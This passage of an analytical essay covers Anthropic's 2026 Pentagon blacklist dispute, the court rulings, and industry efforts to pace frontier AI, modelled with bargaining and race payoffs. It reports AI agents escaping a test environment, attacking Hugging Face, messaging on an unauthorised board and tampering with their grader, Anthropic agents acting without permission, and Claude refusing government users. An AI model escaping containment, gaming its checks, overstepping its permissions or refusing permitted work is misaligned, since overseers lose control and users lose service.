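| None | 0 | 50 |
| One | 56 | 22 |
| Two | 73 | 14 |
| Three | 78 | 11 |

Anthropic loses most of its leverage to the first rival. The others mainly make it more certain that somebody will accept.

A blacklist would also lower Anthropic's disagreement payoff. If it lowers that payoff by 40 and leaves the department's unchanged, Anthropic's share falls by 20. A sole supplier would still get 30, but a supplier with three rivals would get −9, meaning it would accept a contract that left it worse off than losing the customer without being blacklisted. The threat is also easier to believe when there are rivals, because the department gives up much less by carrying it out.

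Anthropic feared that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the $100 million a year that the contract could have paid.

Anthropic still refused. It described the two limits as essential to its founding purpose, whereas the formula assumes that a party will trade any term for enough money. If Anthropic valued keeping the limits at 60 in the example, it would rather lose 40 to the blacklist. It may also have expected the courts to reduce that loss.

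Public commitments made a compromise harder. Hegseth called his decision final, and Anthropic declared that no punishment would change its position. The two sides were closer in private. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The dispute resembles Schelling's case of two bargainers who have each publicly committed to incompatible demands, except that here a compromise may have been within reach.

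### Replacing Claude took time

The department could not switch suppliers as quickly as Hegseth implied when he mentioned other vendors. In early March, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

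Two models with equal benchmark scores are not immediately interchangeable, because a replacement needs security checks and has to work with the software military users already have. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months. Such delays gave Anthropic some leverage, but only until its rivals' models were ready. The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

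Anthropic kept more leverage where it had a lead. In April, it announced its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". A developer can therefore be hard to replace for a particular task even when others match its general capabilities.

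### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, because the department had used two different laws.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
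| Practical effect | Blocks the wider ban on agencies and contractors | Lets the department exclude Claude from its own contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She found that it had gone further because officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law and held that Anthropic could be a risk without any hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

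The appeals court took into account Claude's past refusals of requests from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved these problems. According to Lin, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Those refusals are therefore weak evidence of how the military version would behave.

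The courts left Hegseth with much less than he had threatened. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, had already told customers that the formal letter covered only Claude's direct use in the department's contracts. In the example, if the prospect of court relief cuts Anthropic's expected loss from the blacklist from 40 to 10, its share with three rivals rises from −9 to 6. A supplier that trusts the courts can therefore resist a threat that would otherwise force it to accept a bad contract. But Anthropic waited more than five months for its final ruling in California, and a smaller company might not have survived that long.

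On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

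Going into December 2026, the department could therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban. The administration was divided. In September, Michael reaffirmed the blacklist a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments on Anthropic appeared to cast doubt on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

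### Customers, employees and investors

More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the blacklist, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, a record for a stock market debut.

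Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also backed the company in court. This support probably made Anthropic harder to isolate, but it did not stop OpenAI or Google from selling to the department.

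### What a common position would have changed

If all three rivals had also refused the clause, the department's disagreement payoff in the example would have fallen from 78 to 0. Anthropic's share would have risen from 11 to 50, or from −9 to 30 under the threat of a blacklist. But a single rival that was certain to accept would have brought Anthropic's share back down to 10, even without a blacklist. The AI developers were competing to sell to a single buyer, whereas in 1995 the computer companies stayed united as buyers while the two disc camps competed to sell to them.

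The developers would not have needed to agree on much. OpenAI says it has limits like Anthropic's, and Altman wanted the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. A shared text containing only the two limits might have been enough if Google and xAI had also signed it.

Several things made it hard for developers to jointly refuse the department's terms. Any developer that accepted them could hope to win the classified work that Anthropic was about to lose. The companies had known about the demand since at least January, but Hegseth's ultimatum came only three days before the deadline. Amodei and OpenAI also distrusted each other, as his memo shows. If the companies had refused together to sell, they could have been accused of running a cartel.

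A common position among the developers would also have changed which threat the department preferred. Blacklisting all four suppliers would have left it without any leading American model, so that threat would have been hard to believe. Using the Defense Production Act to compel one of them to supply its models would have become more attractive, and a common position would not have protected the developers from such an order.

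A joint refusal would also have strengthened the department's main objection, since four companies would then have been deciding what the military could lawfully do. Congress could avoid that problem by writing the limits into law. A law would bind the department whichever supplier it chose, so no developer would lose a contract by insisting on the limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

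## The 2026 calls to pace frontier AI

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's blacklist in court, it was publicly debating with its competitors whether they should all slow development. Between July and December 2026, the leading American developers exchanged offers and signed a joint document at the White House. They soon agreed to let outsiders check their safety work, but did not agree to slow down.

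### Pauses after the summer's accidents

In July, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from the closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had acted without permission.

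On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a letter calling on the industry to pace its development. That summer, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

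Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the letter with these pauses. The accidents are a more likely cause, because each company had its own to investigate and Anthropic paused the kinds of work that had gone wrong. The two pauses are therefore poor evidence that developers with comparable capabilities match each other's restraint.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months, such a swarm might take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not ask anyone to stop training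 models.

His plan had three steps, each of which needs more parties than the one before:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support.
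3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei called the first step the key to verifying any later promise about pace, so Anthropic was offering monitoring before anyone had agreed on what to monitor. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports his view, because equally capable developers in the model sustain pacing only if a breach is detected quickly or the danger is very high.

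### Nine hours of replies

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. on a Saturday and that the heads of three rival laboratories had endorsed it by evening. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

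Only Altman matched anything specific, saying that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk proposed no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research.

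Altman wrote that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs. On this view, a company paces itself by doing its safety work properly, and companies don't have to agree on a speed.

Others did not support the calls. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their campaign was either an attempt to write rules that favoured them or an election trick.

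Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to back a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal mattered most for the second step, because Amodei expected the companies to need the government's help with it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page text commits each company to four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine describes:

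- internal monitoring of what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. Its text, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is close to Huang's position. The companies are to meet regularly about standards, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The economist Gan (2026) adds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits, and has no provision on how fast they may develop AI.

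Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Berkowitz does not list him among the executives who endorsed the essay on 12 September. The accord brought Google, Meta and xAI into a weaker version of Amodei's first step. They promised to work with an outside auditor but did not promise employee-like access or a right to publish.

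### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic produced the most detailed evidence that it was keeping its promise. In mid-October, it said that six employees of METR had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

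Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Other evaluators still have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, depends on Anthropic for money. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies and whose pay does not depend on their findings. An evaluator that meets this standard may still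 be reluctant to lose a large client. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The right to publish partly addresses this concern, because other experts can check a published assessment no matter who paid for it.

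Less is public about OpenAI. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's embedded evaluators as a promise. In early December, thezvi credited the laboratories in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* with letting evaluators in, but thought they had not given the full access they promised, because they had intellectual property to hide.

Anthropic again acted alone in slowing development. Amodei (2026) described its measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei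 said that no accident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work were not far enough along by January.

Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This broke no promise, since Hassabis had endorsed only a direction. It is hard to tell from those releases whether Google changed its pace after September, because a company usually starts work on a model months before releasing it. Anthropic began its own hold on releases after Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

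### Which measures the companies matched

The measures differ in what they cost a company and in how much of them a rival can observe.

| Measure | Main cost | What rivals can observe | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls and a board committee | Staff time | Very little | Six companies signed |
| Outside auditor | Fees and some disclosure | Findings, if published | Six companies signed |
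| Embedded evaluators | Money and the risk of leaked methods | The evaluators' published findings | Anthropic offered, OpenAI matched |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | Somewhat slower research | Anthropic's word, unless evaluators report on it | Anthropic alone |
| Six-week training delay | Lost progress | Anthropic's word, and perhaps later release dates | Anthropic alone |
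| Joint limits on pace | Lost progress for everyone | Little without inspection | No agreement |

One theory is that developers with nearly equal capabilities match each other's measures when these cost little and are easy to observe, and leave the rest to an outside enforcer. The cost column fits this theory well. Visibility explains much less, because all six companies accepted internal controls that their rivals can hardly see. They had more trouble with embedded evaluators, who make a company's conduct more visible but might reveal too much, like the arms inspectors Coe and Vaynman describe.

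Anthropic's delay does not fit the theory, since it sacrifices progress, is hard to verify and has not been matched by other developers. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, or about half the three-point gap between the leaders and Google in October. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". A company that values safety for its own sake, or worries about its own security, may still think the delay is worthwhile.

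The lack of an agreement on pace also does not prove that the companies thought they would lose too much by slowing down. They may have feared competition law, and the president opposed a slowdown. Less than three months passed between Amodei's two essays, which is little time to negotiate an agreement that requires inspections.

Congress would be the theory's outside enforcer. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, and a government agency could extend the wait. If all research stopped for that long, each company would lose 2.3 to 3.5 points. The actual loss would be smaller because people and older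 models would continue the research. No company would fall behind the others by complying.

Such a law looked unlikely to pass soon. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and a bill might get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass, such as whistleblower protections and a requirement to secure model weights.

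### Promises without a price

The developers did not bargain over their offers. Anthropic attached no conditions to its promise to admit evaluators, and Altman asked for nothing in return when he matched it. Musk and Hassabis gave their support without naming terms.

Several things that could have served as payments or threats did change hands or come up, but none of them was tied to a rival's safety commitment:

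- **Money.** Anthropic's money went to Accenture, an evaluator, and so gave no competitor a reason to slow down.
- **Safety methods.** Amodei expects other companies to adopt methods that Anthropic publishes. A rival can use them whether or not it slows down.
- **Legislation.** Amodei wants a law that binds companies unwilling to cooperate. A threat to lobby for such a law could push a rival into a voluntary deal, but only if Anthropic would drop the demand in return. Amodei supports the law in any case.
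- **Reputation.** Sacks threatened to treat inaction as proof of bad faith. He was an outside critic, and the penalty was embarrassment.

Anthropic also puts pressure on its rivals through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, matching the practice improves a company's chance of hiring good researchers, which could help explain why OpenAI matched the evaluators within hours. This pressure works only for practices that job candidates can hear about and care about, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice merely to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.

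### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Competition law makes open bargaining over pace risky. The Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could view a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exceptions for joint research only partly protect such deals. Under one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts still weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks a standard for safety or the pace of research differs from an agreement on prices, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

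Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation before it addressed safety. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. These statements are compatible because some safety measures don't require an agreement between competitors. A company can give evaluators access or delay its own model without one, even if it hopes others will follow, but four companies that set a common delay have made an agreement.

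Conditional commitments fall between the two, because a competition authority might read "We will wait three months if you do" as an invitation to collude. The law therefore discourages the offers that would be most useful when developers have comparable capabilities, while leaving companies free to make unconditional ones, which rivals can exploit. The accord does not solve this problem, because its signatories are to meet regularly about standards but have no new legal protection for what they agree.

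Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to any waiver. He argues that a small group of companies with common commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. An act of Congress would meet part of his objection, because the companies would not have to negotiate the limits among themselves, but one country would still set the rules.

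### The charge of protecting incumbents

Gomez's worry is one version of a wider complaint that pacing would protect the leading companies. The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would crush newcomers, which cannot afford to comply, and might restrict the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that incumbents would get to write the rules for frontier laboratories and then shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei has no plan for restraining the officials who would enforce the rules.

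Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to who would be in charge, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow everyone down. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Amodei's proposals are poorly suited to protecting an incumbent. An incumbent that wanted a lenient law would ask for one national standard and immunity for companies that comply with it. Amodei, by contrast, wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas and companies that follow the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would also let smaller competitors catch up. By December, Anthropic had also partly met Sacks's challenge, if its account of its own delay is accurate.

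The critics' arguments are stronger on costs and on who sets the standard. Anthropic's share of the Accenture project is at least $200 million a year. If a law required evaluation on that scale from every developer, few new companies could pay for it. Public or pooled funding would help, as would applying the law only above a high capability threshold. An equal delay for all the leading developers would also preserve their order.

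### Gan's calculation for the accord

Gan's November 2026 paper estimates how much the accord changes the speed of development. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months.

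At full speed, each laboratory spends 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the length and the probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, each keeps a basic stake and one also wins a prize worth half of the total value. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

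Slowing down gives safety research more time, and Gan measures how much an extra month reduces the accumulated danger. Under a common rule, the laboratories should keep slowing down as long as a month is worth more than the monthly discount rate, *r*. A laboratory that races stops slowing down much earlier, once a month is worth no more than

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ is the advantage from a month's head start and π is the prize's share of the total value. With *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the three racing laboratories stop at about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The first term is there because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The second is the value of taking the prize from a rival, and it makes up most of the total.

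The research shares and risks in the table are Gan's. The payoffs follow from his formula, with the payoff from a three-way race set at 100.

| | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff of the first laboratory | Payoff of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% | 100 | 100 |
| One cuts research to 10% | 46% | 68% | 99 | 141 |
| One cuts research to 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 79 | 212 |
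| A rule holds all three at 10% | 10% | 52% | 187 | 187 |
| A rule holds all three at 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% | 332 | 332 |

The 0.06% in the last row is the best common share for the laboratories as a group. At that share, capability research nearly stops and the period lengthens to 69 months.

Because the accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed, it does not slow the race in this model. Its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work. If they led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further, but the laboratories respond to the greater safety by racing faster, spending 75% of their computing power on research. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk would be 4%.

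Gan concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and the table supports this, though a fall from 75% to 57% would still be large. A moderate cut, to 10%, barely lowers the laboratory's payoff, because its higher chance of surviving nearly offsets its lower chance of winning. The deeper cut lowers its payoff by about a fifth and more than doubles each rival's. In the model, either rival could therefore make a side payment that fully compensates the laboratory and still be far better off, though each would prefer that the other paid.

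These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He assumes the 50% research share and then works out how strong the contest must be to produce it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Each laboratory also picks one research share for the whole period, so none can punish a rival that speeds up, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan is likely to be too pessimistic about voluntary pacing if the laboratories can watch each other closely. The accord has no terms on speed, and the finding that it leaves the race as fast as before follows almost directly from that. The more informative result is that even a large increase in safety spending achieves little while the race goes on.

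Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, which is for every laboratory to publish its capability research immediately and completely. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. However, the model leaves out foreign competitors, who could also read the research.

### China as the outside competitor

Amodei wrote in September that American companies can slow down together only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the companies slowed any further. He estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6% if there is no limit on how long it can delay the end of the period, but only to 47% if the delay is limited to 12 months. By this estimate, most of the benefit of a domestic pact depends on what China does.

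The two governments took a small first step in September. During a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei suggests starting with agreements that require neither side to give up much, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He ranks common tests before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a full slowdown as progressively harder. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but no comparable method exists for observing how fast a laboratory's AI is improving itself.

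According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does want to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Wiblin argues that tighter controls would strengthen the American position in talks over a treaty. The controls would do so mainly if the United States were willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, but Amodei would rather keep them to protect the lead that makes an American slowdown possible.
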